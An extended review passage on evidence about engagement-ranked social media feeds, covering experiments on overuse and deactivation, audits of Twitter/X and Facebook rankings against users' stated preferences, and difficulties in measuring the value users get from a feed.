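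Another random group could set daily time limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and most participants could not immediately override them. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them to the end of the experiment. Use in this group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Participants valued three more weeks of access to the limits at $4.20 on average. It is hard to explain why people would pay to restrict themselves unless they expect to want something different later.

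Allcott and colleagues used a model to estimate from these results what share of use self-control problems cause. If demand is linear, the $2.50 bonus implies that each dollar per hour reduces use by about 22 minutes a day. The limits reduced use by 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks, so temptation raised use about as much as a subsidy of $1.09 an hour would. They also estimate that, because of habit, an extra minute a day over three weeks leads to another 0.34 minutes a day in the next three weeks and 0.10 in the three after that. Without temptation, people would use the apps less and gradually lose the habit, which roughly doubles the effect from 24 to 48 minutes a day. That is 31% of the 153-minute daily total, the paper's best-known result.

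The experiment measured only about half of that figure, and the other half comes from the model. The paper acknowledges an awkward result: if the habit were fading, the effect of the limits should have grown over time, but it shrank slightly. On the other hand, the paper makes the cautious assumption that the limits removed all temptation, and most of its nineteen alternative calculations give a larger share. The measured 16% seems firmer, though even that may not apply to people outside the study. Participants set limits that matched their ideal use with step-by-step guidance from the surveys, and only 5% of them had used any such app before. Most people may not know about these tools or may find them too easy to evade, but they may also not mind losing the time very much.

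The participants were partly aware of the problem. Those who received no treatment underestimated their use in the coming weeks by about six minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. This kind of error can lead people to open an app when doing so leaves them worse off, but it is small on average. Participants also correctly predicted that the bonus would have lasting effects, so they seem to have known about the habit. Yet they hardly cut back in the weeks before the bonus began, even though doing so would have made the later reduction easier.

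Averages also hide large differences between people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes a day for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. A platform that demoted moreish posts for everyone might help the heaviest users a lot and slightly annoy the rest.

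The cost of the overuse also looks modest. Allcott and colleagues put it at $4.62 per person over three weeks, close to what participants would pay for the limits. It is low because people don't seem to lose much of value in those minutes. They gave up 39% of their use when paid $2.50 for each hour they cut. People can overuse a product and still be much better off for having it. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues scale the cost up to about $20 billion a year for the United States and compare it with estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year.

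### What happens when people leave

If staying on a platform made people much worse off, those who left it should feel much better. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They paid a random 27% of the users on each platform $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and paid the rest $25 to deactivate for only the first week. Everyone therefore knew what it was like to leave, and the comparison covered the following five weeks. Afterwards, all participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious.

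Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. These effects are small, equivalent on average across the questions to about 4% of people moving up one step on a five-step scale, for instance from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". The average psychological intervention, such as a course of therapy or mindfulness, has an effect of 0.27 standard deviations. The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is statistically significant on its own, but not after a correction for the 61 outcomes examined in the study. In an unplanned analysis, the effect of leaving Instagram was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111, which would be worth testing in a study designed to do so.

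The direction of the effect is better established than its size. An earlier four-week experiment with Facebook, by some of the same researchers, found an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations on a broader index. The smallest estimate from the seven previous experiments that kept people off social media for at least a week was an improvement of 0.02, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero in a sample of 151 people. But participants in all such experiments know they have left, and they may report what they think the researchers expect. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited to the 2020 study completed it, so those who did may have been unusually ready for a break.

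People who leave one feed tend to open another. The researchers tracked the phones of some participants and found that those who gave up Instagram spent no less time on their phones overall. Those who gave up Facebook moved about three quarters of their Facebook time to other apps and spent only nine minutes a day less on their phones. The experiment therefore measured the value of Facebook or Instagram relative to mostly other feeds, such as TikTok, YouTube and Twitter. If all of these feeds were equally bad for people, replacing one with another would have no effect.

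Mood is also a different kind of value from the one time limits reveal. People who set a limit have a considered view of how they want to spend their time, and that view may be right even if their mood stays the same. In *Digital Addiction*, the group that received the bonus improved by 0.09 standard deviations on an index of well-being, but nearly all of the improvement was in concentration and freedom from distraction. The changes in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were too small to distinguish from zero. Those participants may have spent their time more as they wished without feeling any happier.

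### When the alternative gets worse

All these estimates compare a user with someone who leaves while everyone else stays. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) argues that this comparison can make a product look valuable even when its users would prefer it not to exist. A student who is not on Instagram may miss invitations and jokes because her friends use it. The app has then made her time off it less valuable, and she will pay to avoid a loss that the app created.

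Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evening is worth 10 to each student if nobody uses the app, 7 if everybody does, and 4 to a student who is the only one not using it. When everyone else uses the app, quitting alone would leave a student worse off by 3, so an economist who took everyone else's use as given would conclude that the app makes each student better off by 3. But each student is worse off by 3 than if the app didn't exist.

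Bursztyn and colleagues tested for such traps among college students with TikTok and Instagram, in experiments where the answers had real consequences. Both platforms benefited the students on the standard measure, but the result was negative for both once the researchers counted the harm to people who don't use them. Large shares of each platform's active users preferred that it not exist. College students are a special case, since much of their social life runs through a few apps that nearly everyone around them uses. A middle-aged user who watches woodworking videos by strangers has much less reason to fear being left out. But the finding makes the comparison between $20 billion of overuse and hundreds of billions in benefits less reassuring, because a standard estimate of those benefits includes whatever people would pay to avoid exclusion.

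It also removes another safeguard from the two-selves model, in which W is fixed and a user who would lose by opening the app stays away. If W falls as the app spreads, someone can foresee her behaviour perfectly, open the app for good reasons, and still be worse off than before the app existed. Self-control problems could make this worse. Allcott and colleagues point out that if one person's use draws others in, her overuse raises theirs, and their habits then keep it high. Neither their model nor their 31% estimate includes this effect.

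### Use of a platform and ranking of a feed

These experiments changed whether or how long people used a platform, but not how it ranked posts. They support the claim that time spent overstates value for many users, but they don't identify the posts for which it does, which premise 1 requires, or show that ranking on engagement favours such posts, which premise 2 claims. The six products in *Digital Addiction* included web browsers, which don't rank posts, although people can use them to open Facebook. Deactivation removes messages from relatives, birthday reminders, groups and notifications along with the ranked feed. The students who wished that TikTok did not exist were judging the whole product.

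A reverse-chronological feed can also be moreish, because it scrolls endlessly and the next post might always be the interesting one. To find out how much ranking adds to this, researchers would have to randomly assign users of one platform to different ranking rules and measure how much more people in each group use the feed than they want to. If engagement ranking promotes moreish posts, this gap should be wider in the group that gets it. If it mostly finds posts that people value, people in that group should spend more time on the feed and want to spend it there.

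Allcott and colleagues propose a similar test for individual features. A feature is addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance to do without it, and merely engaging if they would choose in advance to keep it. One could apply this test to ranking by asking users on Monday which rule should order their feed on Tuesday, and not letting them change their choice. Audits that compare what engagement-ranked feeds show with what users say they want address ranking more directly than deactivation studies do, because they examine the posts themselves.

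## How engagement-ranked feeds compare with what users say they want

To audit a feed, researchers compare the posts that a ranking selects with the posts the same person would have seen without it, and ask the person about both. Twitter (now X) suited this kind of study in early 2023 because its users could choose between a ranked feed and a reverse-chronological one. Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited the feeds of 806 American users that February and reported the results in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, so they could not choose comparisons to suit the results.

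### Ten ranked tweets and ten recent ones

Participants installed a browser extension that copied the top of their ranked feed while an overlay hid it. At the same time, the researchers requested the latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. They kept the first ten tweets from each feed, excluding advertisements, and showed both sets in random order. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both feeds, according to the supplement to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

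For every tweet, participants judged how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author was, and how much of each emotion the tweet made them feel. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter (yes, no or indifferent). If they considered a tweet political, they rated it from far left to far right, said whether its author was hostile to the other side, and reported whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and the right. The survey took about half an hour and paid $10. People could repeat it up to four times over seventeen days, and it produced 1,730 usable responses.

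The table shows some of the 26 outcomes. Emotion ratings run from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). For preference, a yes counts as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1, so the average is the share of yes answers minus the share of no answers. The last column gives the effect in standard deviations of participants' averages for the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Chronological | Ranked | Effect in SD |
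|---|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | 0.94 | 1.03 | +0.12 |
| Share of tweets hostile to the author's political out-group | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Stated preference, all tweets | 0.507 | 0.526 | +0.06 |
| Stated preference, political tweets | 0.519 | 0.465 | −0.18 |

Both averages for expressed anger are well below 1, which stands for "slightly" angry, although the effect looks large in standard deviations. The share of tweets hostile to the other side (out-group animosity) rose from about one in twelve to one in nine. The change was larger among political tweets, where expressed anger rose from 1.13 to 1.44, or 0.75 standard deviations. Ranked tweets also made participants feel worse about the opposing side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own, by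 0.08.

The ranked tweets left people happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected happiness to rise and the other three feelings to fall, because a company that tests its feed for retention should end up with a pleasant one. If value is defined as mood, these mixed results make it hard to say which feed was better.

On stated preference, the ranked feed did slightly better than the chronological feed. Yes answers exceeded no answers by 52.6 percentage points in the ranked feed and 50.7 in the chronological feed. For political tweets, the ranked feed did worse, with a lead of 46.5 points compared with 51.9. Users wanted political tweets about as much as other tweets in the chronological feed, but less than other tweets in the ranked feed. The ranking therefore seems to have picked better non-political tweets and worse political ones.

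If value means stated preference, this evidence supports the premises that engagement and value diverge for political posts and that ranking favours the posts for which they diverge. It doesn't support the second premise for the feed as a whole. But chronological order is easy to improve on, because it ignores what a tweet is about. In Twitter's own A/B tests, the ranked feed led people to spend more time on the platform. Yet despite all the data Twitter recorded about each person, the ranked feed raised the lead of yes over no answers by only two points.

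The ranked feed also contained tweets from accounts that users did not follow, which may explain part of the result, since people may be more likely to say they want tweets like an author's if they already follow that author. The participants were younger than American Twitter users overall, and 77% of them leaned left. Their politics could have affected how they judged tone, but the language model GPT-4 labelled the same tweets for emotion, hostility and political leaning, and its labels showed a similar pattern.

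### A feed built from the answers

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, sorted them by that person's answers, and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This feed contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and out-group animosity than the engagement-ranked feed.

The simulated feed contained less animosity mainly because people had rejected tweets that attacked their own side. It showed fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's side, but the share of tweets attacking the opponents stayed about the same. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly from those that the engagement-ranked tweets produced.

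If value means stated preference, this result is a success, because people saw more of what they asked for. It is a drawback for someone who thinks people should hear from their opponents, or who cares about the targets of the remaining attacks. The result may also come from asking about one tweet at a time. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* judged their feeds as a whole and considered the balance of perspectives. Someone could want a few tweets from the other side in every session and still say no to most of them individually.

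If yes answers lead no answers by about 50 percentage points, people must have said yes to between half and three quarters of the tweets. Many participants therefore wanted more tweets than their feed had places for, and random tie-breaking decided which ones they got. In a variation, Milli and colleagues broke ties by choosing the tweets with less out-group animosity. This greatly reduced hostile tweets without increasing the share from the reader's own side. It did not lower the feed's stated-preference score, since it only chose between tweets with equal scores.

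The simulation shows what a feed would look like if a platform knew everyone's answers. A real platform would have to predict most of them, and some of the predictions would be wrong. But it could choose from thousands of tweets. The simulation chose from only twenty, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, and polite tweets from political opponents may have been scarce in such a small pool.

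### The values that X amplified

People can also describe what they care about in general, without rating any posts. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared such descriptions with the posts that X promoted in September and October 2024. The 715 participants were American X users, selected to match national proportions by ethnicity, gender and party.

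The comparison uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of nineteen basic values, such as caring, tradition and societal security. Participants reported how much each value mattered to them. Epstein and colleagues then labelled the values expressed in posts from the participants' feeds, using a language model they had trained on human judgements and adapted to differences in how people read the same post. For posts by accounts the participants followed, they used these labels to estimate how a post's values affected its chance of promotion into the "For You" feed.

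Posts that expressed tradition, conformity to rules and societal security gained most from the ranking. Posts that expressed caring, dependability or concern for nature and for people everywhere lost. (Schwartz's theory groups the favoured values as "conservation", which refers to order and continuity and not to a political party.)

Epstein and colleagues then calculated a rank correlation for each participant, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. Participants' own values had an average correlation of 0.302 with the values common in posts from accounts they followed, and Democrats and Republicans did not differ. The correlation with the values that the ranking amplified was −0.150. The table shows the results by party and adds the posts that participants engaged with in the following day.

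| Correlation of users' own values with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values amplified by the ranking | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

A second, preregistered study found a similar gap between the parties, with −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. The negative result for Democrats therefore seems reliable, but it is unclear whether the result for Republicans is positive or negative.

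Replies stand out in the table because people often use them to argue with a post, whereas a like or a repost usually endorses it. As Epstein and colleagues point out, Twitter's 2023 code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with posts that offend her values may therefore cause the system to show her more of them, and her replies to those posts may strengthen the effect. Ana's furious reply to the video mocking nurses would have worked in the same way.

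The evidence for this loop is thin. The data on personal engagement cover 961 actions by 149 people, and only about 65 of those actions (6.8%) were replies, divided between two parties. Epstein and colleagues say that the explanation still needs a causal test. Likes and reposts, which made up nearly all the engagement, went to posts that matched people's values. The paper does not show that users are generally more likely to engage with content they disagree with, although *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an account of the study by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), reports that they are.

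Someone may also want posts that don't express the values she ranks highest. Ana might put caring first and still want to know about burglaries on her street, and a post about burglaries would probably count as expressing security. The amplification estimates also pool many people's feeds, so they describe what X promoted on average, not what it promoted to any one user. The study is therefore weaker evidence about which posts users want than the 2023 audit, which asked users about the posts directly. The study's result is consistent with *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), in which users set the values that ordered their feed and the new order was uncorrelated with the engagement feed's.

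### Friends' posts on Facebook

Milli and colleagues found that stated preferences favoured people's own political side. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023), however, found that on Facebook engagement ranking favoured people's own group, defined by race in the United States and by religion in India, while stated preferences did not.

Their explanation is that people act on prejudice more when they act quickly. In their model, a post has a utility u for the user. The probability that she engages with it is a logistic function of u if the author belongs to her own group and of u(1 − b) if not, where b is larger for hasty behaviour than for deliberate behaviour. With u = 1 and b = 0.2, she engages with 73% of her own group's posts and 69% of equally good posts by others. A system that learns from her clicks will then rank posts from outside her group too low.

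Agan and colleagues tested the effect of haste by asking 981 people to choose four films from a list of recommendations. Each recommendation had a randomly assigned name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. People who had fifteen minutes chose films recommended by their own group 1.4 percentage points more often than other films. For people who had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, the difference was 3.1 points. A ranking algorithm trained on the hurried choices put own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others, compared with about one place for an algorithm trained on the slower choices.

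A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave less support. The own-group preference was 0.8 points when participants weren't rushed and 0.5 points when they were, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. The algorithm trained on hurried choices still showed a larger bias than the one trained on unhurried choices, 3.3 places compared with 1.9. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages away much of the noise in individual choices, which can make a small bias visible. But it also learns any bias that appears in its training data by chance.

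In the Facebook audit, 662 American users shared their screens during a video call. Interviewers recorded the first sixty posts in each user's News Feed and the apparent race of each poster. Participants rated each of these people's posts from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). News Feed ranked posts by people of the participant's own race 1.19 places higher than equally wanted posts by people of other races. Among 200 Hindu and Muslim users in India, the difference was 1.11 places.

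A shift of only one place in sixty was enough to put own-group posts from the least wanted quarter above other people's posts from the next quarter up. This could happen only because what participants said they wanted had so little influence on the order. The correlation between the two was positive, but evidently not strong.

Among 104 participants whose recent activity the interviewers also recorded, friends from the participant's own group accounted for 44.7% of the ten posts people most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten posts shown, and 59.9% of the ten posts people had most recently reacted to or commented on. Ranking by stated preference would therefore have shown these people more posts from outside their group.

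Agan and colleagues contrast News Feed with "People You May Know", Facebook's list of suggested friends, reasoning that people think longer before adding a friend than before liking a post. Among 436 American users, they found no detectable own-group bias in that list. The contrast is suggestive, but interviewers asked participants how familiar each suggested friend was, not how much they wanted to add them. The two tests therefore differ in both the algorithm and the question participants answered.

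### Why the two audits disagree

Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty is partly deliberate, so it remains when people stop to think, whereas racial and religious favouritism is mostly automatic. Their survey answers are consistent with this but do not test it. A test would vary how long people have to judge political posts, as Agan and colleagues did with films. There is also some reason to doubt that people choose their political sources carefully. *Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2026) reports a five-week experiment with more than 3,000 American Facebook users, who were largely passive in choosing which news outlets to follow. A like-minded list of outlets is therefore poor evidence of a considered preference, although this finding is about the outlets people follow, not the posts they want.

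Another possible explanation is embarrassment. Telling an interviewer that you can skip one Black friend's post after another is much more awkward than telling an online form that you don't want tweets from Republicans. Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about race, and that none of the fifty they asked had guessed. They also argue that people would have had to keep a running tally to hide a bias, but someone could just add a point whenever a post came from a friend of another race. They add that the friend suggestions showed no bias, although people could have been embarrassed there too. This doesn't settle the matter, because the question about friend suggestions was about familiarity.

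The simplest explanation may be that Agan and colleagues grouped posts by author, while Milli and colleagues grouped them by political content. A wedding photo is much the same whoever posts it, but a tweet from the other side may insult the reader, and she can reject the insult after careful thought without being prejudiced against anyone. The simulated feed fits this explanation, since the hostility it removed was mostly aimed at the reader's own side.

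People also engage differently with the two kinds of out-group. On Facebook they mostly reacted to friends from their own group, and on X they sometimes replied to opponents to argue. The model by Agan and colleagues allows for both. For an unwelcome post (u = −1), the formula gives a 27% chance of engagement if the author belongs to the user's group and 31% if not. Taken literally, it predicts too little engagement with good posts by outsiders and too much with bad ones.

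These explanations may all be partly true. Researchers could separate them by having the same people rate the same posts without an interviewer, both with and without time pressure, and then sorting the posts by author and by content. Until then, it isn't safe to assume that either engagement or stated preference generally favours people's own group.

### Turning the ranking off

Audits compare feeds at a single moment, so to study longer-term effects, researchers have randomly assigned users to ranked or chronological feeds for weeks. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues did this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, in cooperation with Meta, which owns both platforms. According to the summary in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026),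 people with a chronological feed engaged less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. The main attitudes that Guess and colleagues measured were political, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people were more satisfied with either feed.

Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X from July to September 2023, without the company's involvement. They paid users to keep either the ranked "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Before it began, 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. Because the researchers assigned the feeds at random, they could separately measure the effects of switching the ranking on and off.

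Turning ranking on increased use among people who had previously used the chronological feed. 82% of those who moved to the ranked feed said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed. A combined measure of engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations. Switching the ranking off lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

Switching the ranking on or off had no significant effect on well-being, which the researchers measured with questions about life satisfaction. A rough calculation from their results suggests that switching it off could have improved well-being by at most 0.03 standard deviations. That is about half the improvement in emotional state from leaving Facebook in the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, though the two studies asked different questions. The range for switching the ranking on is wider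 and includes a loss of up to 0.10 standard deviations.

Life satisfaction is an imprecise measure of a feed's value because so much else affects it. More specific questions can reveal differences that it misses, but the result can depend on which question is asked. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports experiments in which people were more likely to choose recommendations that matched what they actually wanted, and enjoyed them more. But they felt their time was better spent on recommendations that matched what they ideally wanted, and they were more willing to go back to the service that provided those.

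The posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected also suggest that X's ranked feed doesn't match what people said they used X for. About 68% of the people on the ranked feed said they used X for hard news. But news organisations accounted for 27% of posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the ranked one, while the share from entertainment accounts rose from 42% to 52%. This doesn't prove that people on the ranked feed were less informed, because news can also reach them through other accounts.

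### Changed attitudes and welfare

Switching the ranking on moved people's political views to the right. Their policy priorities became more conservative (by 0.11 standard deviations), they were more inclined to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.08), and their views on the war in Ukraine became more pro-Kremlin (0.12). Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not change. Switching the ranking off had no detectable effect on any of these views.

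Gauthier and colleagues trace this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed promoted conservative activists, and some participants began to follow them. Those accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so users keep seeing them after turning the ranking off. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who spent the study on the ranked one had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds by the end. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the rest in ways the surveys did not record, which could explain part of the asymmetry.

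This finding also makes the audits harder to interpret. Milli and colleagues and Epstein and colleagues both used posts from followed accounts as the baseline, and most users had probably found some of those accounts through the ranked feed. The ranked feed may therefore differ less from this baseline than from the feed of someone who had never used ranking. For the same reason, the lack of political effects on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 does not show that years of ranking had no such effects.

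A change of attitude isn't by itself a loss of welfare. Suppose a user comes to think that inflation matters more than climate policy. She may have learned something true, been misled, or been reminded of a worry she already had, and the experiment did not distinguish these cases. Ashton and Franklin hold that it matters whether she would welcome the change on reflection, but the surveys recorded only what participants believed. Calling the shift itself a harm to her implies that her new opinions are worse than her old ones. A critic can argue that from the evidence about Ukraine or Trump, but the argument would be about politics rather than her welfare.

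A feed that changes its users' political opinions also affects other people, because those users vote. An undisclosed political tilt in a feed that millions of people use could be a serious problem for a democracy even if every user were content with the feed. A feed can also waste a user's time without changing her politics, so the null result from Facebook and Instagram is not evidence that ranking served their users well.

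### How old the evidence is

None of these studies describes the feed that X runs today. Agan and colleagues finished their Facebook audit by January 2023, and the newest data, from Epstein and colleagues, date from autumn 2024. X has since replaced its ranking model with the Grok-based transformer.

The direction of any change is hard to guess. By August 2026, replies had lost much of their advantage over likes in the ranking formula. If the old system showed people posts that offended them because those posts drew angry replies, the new weights should weaken the effect. But the new formula also rewards every second of viewing, and people can look at a post that offends them without replying.

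## Why value is hard to measure

The audits of X and Facebook judged feeds largely by what people said they wanted to see. These answers are only evidence of value, and they can mislead just as clicks can. Value to a user is a construct, like intelligence or social class. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers have to define it and infer it from things they can observe.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) traces many of the harms that computer systems cause to a gap between a construct and how it is measured. One example is software that picks American patients for extra medical care. The care programmes aim to help the people with the greatest needs, and many of the models estimate those needs from the expected cost of treatment. But cost also depends on how easily people can get care, and Black and white patients with similar needs had very different past costs.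 Only 18% of the patients that one model picked were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average. Predicting cost perfectly would not have solved this problem, just as predicting perfectly who will reply to a post would not show who values it.

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish validity, how well a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure, from reliability, how closely repeated measurements agree. They mention a New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next, which suggests that the scoring was unreliable. By contrast, a platform can record watch time very precisely, but that does not make it a valid measure of value.

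### Five kinds of evidence

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a handbook that test designers treat as authoritative, lists five kinds of evidence for validity. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021), which presents a statistical model for inferring value from behaviour on Twitter, explains what each kind would mean for a feed. A platform might, for example, propose to count a post as valuable if the user likes it.

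Evidence based on content concerns whether a measure covers the whole construct. A measure based on likes would miss the report on lead in the water that frightened Ana, and so would one based on anything else she did that evening. Milli, Belli and Hardt conclude that platforms need to give users richer ways to respond, because otherwise no formula based on behaviour will capture value.

Evidence about cognitive processes is evidence about why people take the actions a platform records. Researchers can find out by asking users. Some Twitter users, for example, liked tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

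Internal structure is about whether the parts of a measure fit together as expected. If the platform combined likes with other behaviour, a like should turn out to be stronger evidence of value than a click, since people often click just to find out what a post is about.

A measure of value should also be related to some variables and unrelated to others. Posts that score high should be ones that users say in surveys they value, and the score should not depend on the author's race or sex. Likes might well fail the second requirement, because in the Facebook audit by Agan and colleagues, friends from a user's own group got a larger share of the user's reactions than they had of the posts the user most wanted to see. Agreement with another measure is reassuring only if the other measure is sound. Jacobs and Wallach warn that two models of the risk of reoffending may agree simply because both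 use arrests instead of crimes.

The last kind of evidence is what happens when the platform uses the measure. If more users complain or quit after the platform starts ranking on likes, it has a reason to revise the measure. A fall in time spent would be harder to interpret, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model a less moreish feed shortens sessions and can leave users better off.

### Logs cover only what the feed showed

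Much of this evidence has to come from a platform's logs, which record reactions only to posts that the system chose to show. Such systems tend to show only what they predict will match a user's interests, as *PUID* (2026), a paper on bias in recommendation data, points out about advertising. Suppose a documentary would please 30,000 of a platform's 100,000 users. The system shows it to the 10,000 who seem most likely to enjoy it, and 8,000 of them do. Judging by the logs, 80% of people value the documentary, but the true share is 30%, because the logs don't include the other 22,000 who would have enjoyed it or most of the people who wouldn't.

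Users also choose what to react to. In a survey reported in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012), about 65% of people said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Most people said they rated songs they loved more often than songs they felt neutral about. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", because whether a rating is missing depends on what it would have been.

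A platform can partly correct for its own choices about who sees a post by giving extra weight to reactions from people who were unlikely to see it. This can't help if some kinds of user had no chance of seeing it. Showing some posts at random gives everyone a chance but makes the feed a little worse for the people who get them.

### Past ranking shapes present behaviour

Someone who watches dog clips every evening may love dogs, or may have got used to what the feed offers. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment on a temporary campaign meant to promote a social good. The campaign changed what people engaged with, and the recommender learned from the new behaviour and shifted the feed towards different categories. The platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended.

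The new feed may suit people better if the campaign uncovered tastes that the system had missed, but it may not if the campaign started a habit. Engagement would rise in both cases, so a company could not use logs from the following month to determine which had happened.

### Short tests

A/B tests avoid some of these problems, but most last two weeks or less. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) summarizes a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities discussed such tests. They largely agreed that a change with a good short-term effect rarely has a bad long-term one. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same launch decision as two months of data.

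They also agreed that reversals are more common in a few areas, one of which is content quality. The paper includes these cases:

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook stopped using some quality signals, such as those against clickbait, for a random group | After one month, about 0.4% more posts viewed | After two years, lower overall activity |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos | After three weeks, 0.5% less watch time | After three months, more watch time |
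| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | At first, less time spent | After a year, more time spent |

A two-week test would probably have shown an effect in the wrong direction in all three cases. Reversals are rare among all tests, but this is not very reassuring because the argument for alternative metrics is mostly about changes like these. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence, partly because companies seldom run long experiments and tend to reserve them for major changes.

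A short test can misstate the size of an effect even when it gets the direction right. According to the workshop, a ranking change on social media takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test picks up only a little over a quarter of it. Short tests also overrepresent heavy users, because people who don't open the app during the test never enter it. The long-term outcome companies want to predict is usually a business measure such as daily active users, so even a two-year test may show only that people use the platform more.

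### Effects that spread between users

A company deciding whether to launch an algorithm wants to know the difference between a platform where everyone has it and one where nobody does. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls this difference the global treatment effect. An ordinary A/B test does not measure it, partly because users in the two groups reply to each other and partly because the two algorithms usually learn from the same data. If the new algorithm tries out fresh posts and discovers which ones are good, the old algorithm benefits too, and the measured difference shrinks.

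*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the distortion from shared data "symbiosis bias". The paper reports signs of it in a test that promoted recent content in some countries but not in others. Among the countries without the change, viewers engaged more with the promoted content in those where viewing had overlapped more with the treated countries before the test.

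Engineers can train each algorithm only on data from its own group, but then both have less data, which may reduce one's performance more than the other's. They can also assign whole clusters of similar users to one version, which works well if the clusters have little in common. This could also help detect the kind of collective trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, since assigning whole schools might reveal a harm that assigning students one by one would miss.

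### From single posts to a whole evening

Ratings of single posts may not add up to the value of a session. Suppose Ana watches thirty clips, and her enjoyment of each is worth 1 to her. The time she gives up is worth 0.5 per clip for the first twenty, and 3 per clip for the last ten because she is losing sleep. On balance, she gains 10 from the first twenty clips and loses 20 from the rest, so the session leaves her worse off by 10. But if she were surveyed about how much she enjoyed each clip, she would rate all thirty the same.

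Posts also affect each other's value. The fifth dog clip is less fun than the first. Over a month, a language lesson is worth much more if the user does the next one too. A survey about the whole evening or month could pick up all of this, but like retention, it would not show which posts were responsible.

### Who answers surveys

Few people answer surveys on a platform they opened for entertainment. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse et al., 2020) reports a response rate of roughly 2% on a large recommender system at Google. The surveys asked only about items people had recently engaged with, not items they had scrolled past. A model trained on these few answers then has to predict how everyone else would answer.

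The people who answer may also be unusual. Suppose heavy users are 20% of users but give 80% of the answers, and that they value 70% of the items they see, while light users value 40%. Then

average of the answers = 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%

average weighted by users = 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%

To get from the first figure to the second, the platform weights each answer by the inverse of the probability that a user of that type responds. If 80 of the 200 heavy users (40%) and 20 of the 800 light users (2.5%) respond, each light user's answer should count sixteen times as much as a heavy user's. But the result then depends mostly on 20 people, which raises its standard error from about 5 percentage points to about 9.

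If heavy users also do 80% of the viewing, people value 64% of everything the platform shows, but the average user values only 46% of what she sees. The right figure depends on a decision about whether people who view more should count for more.

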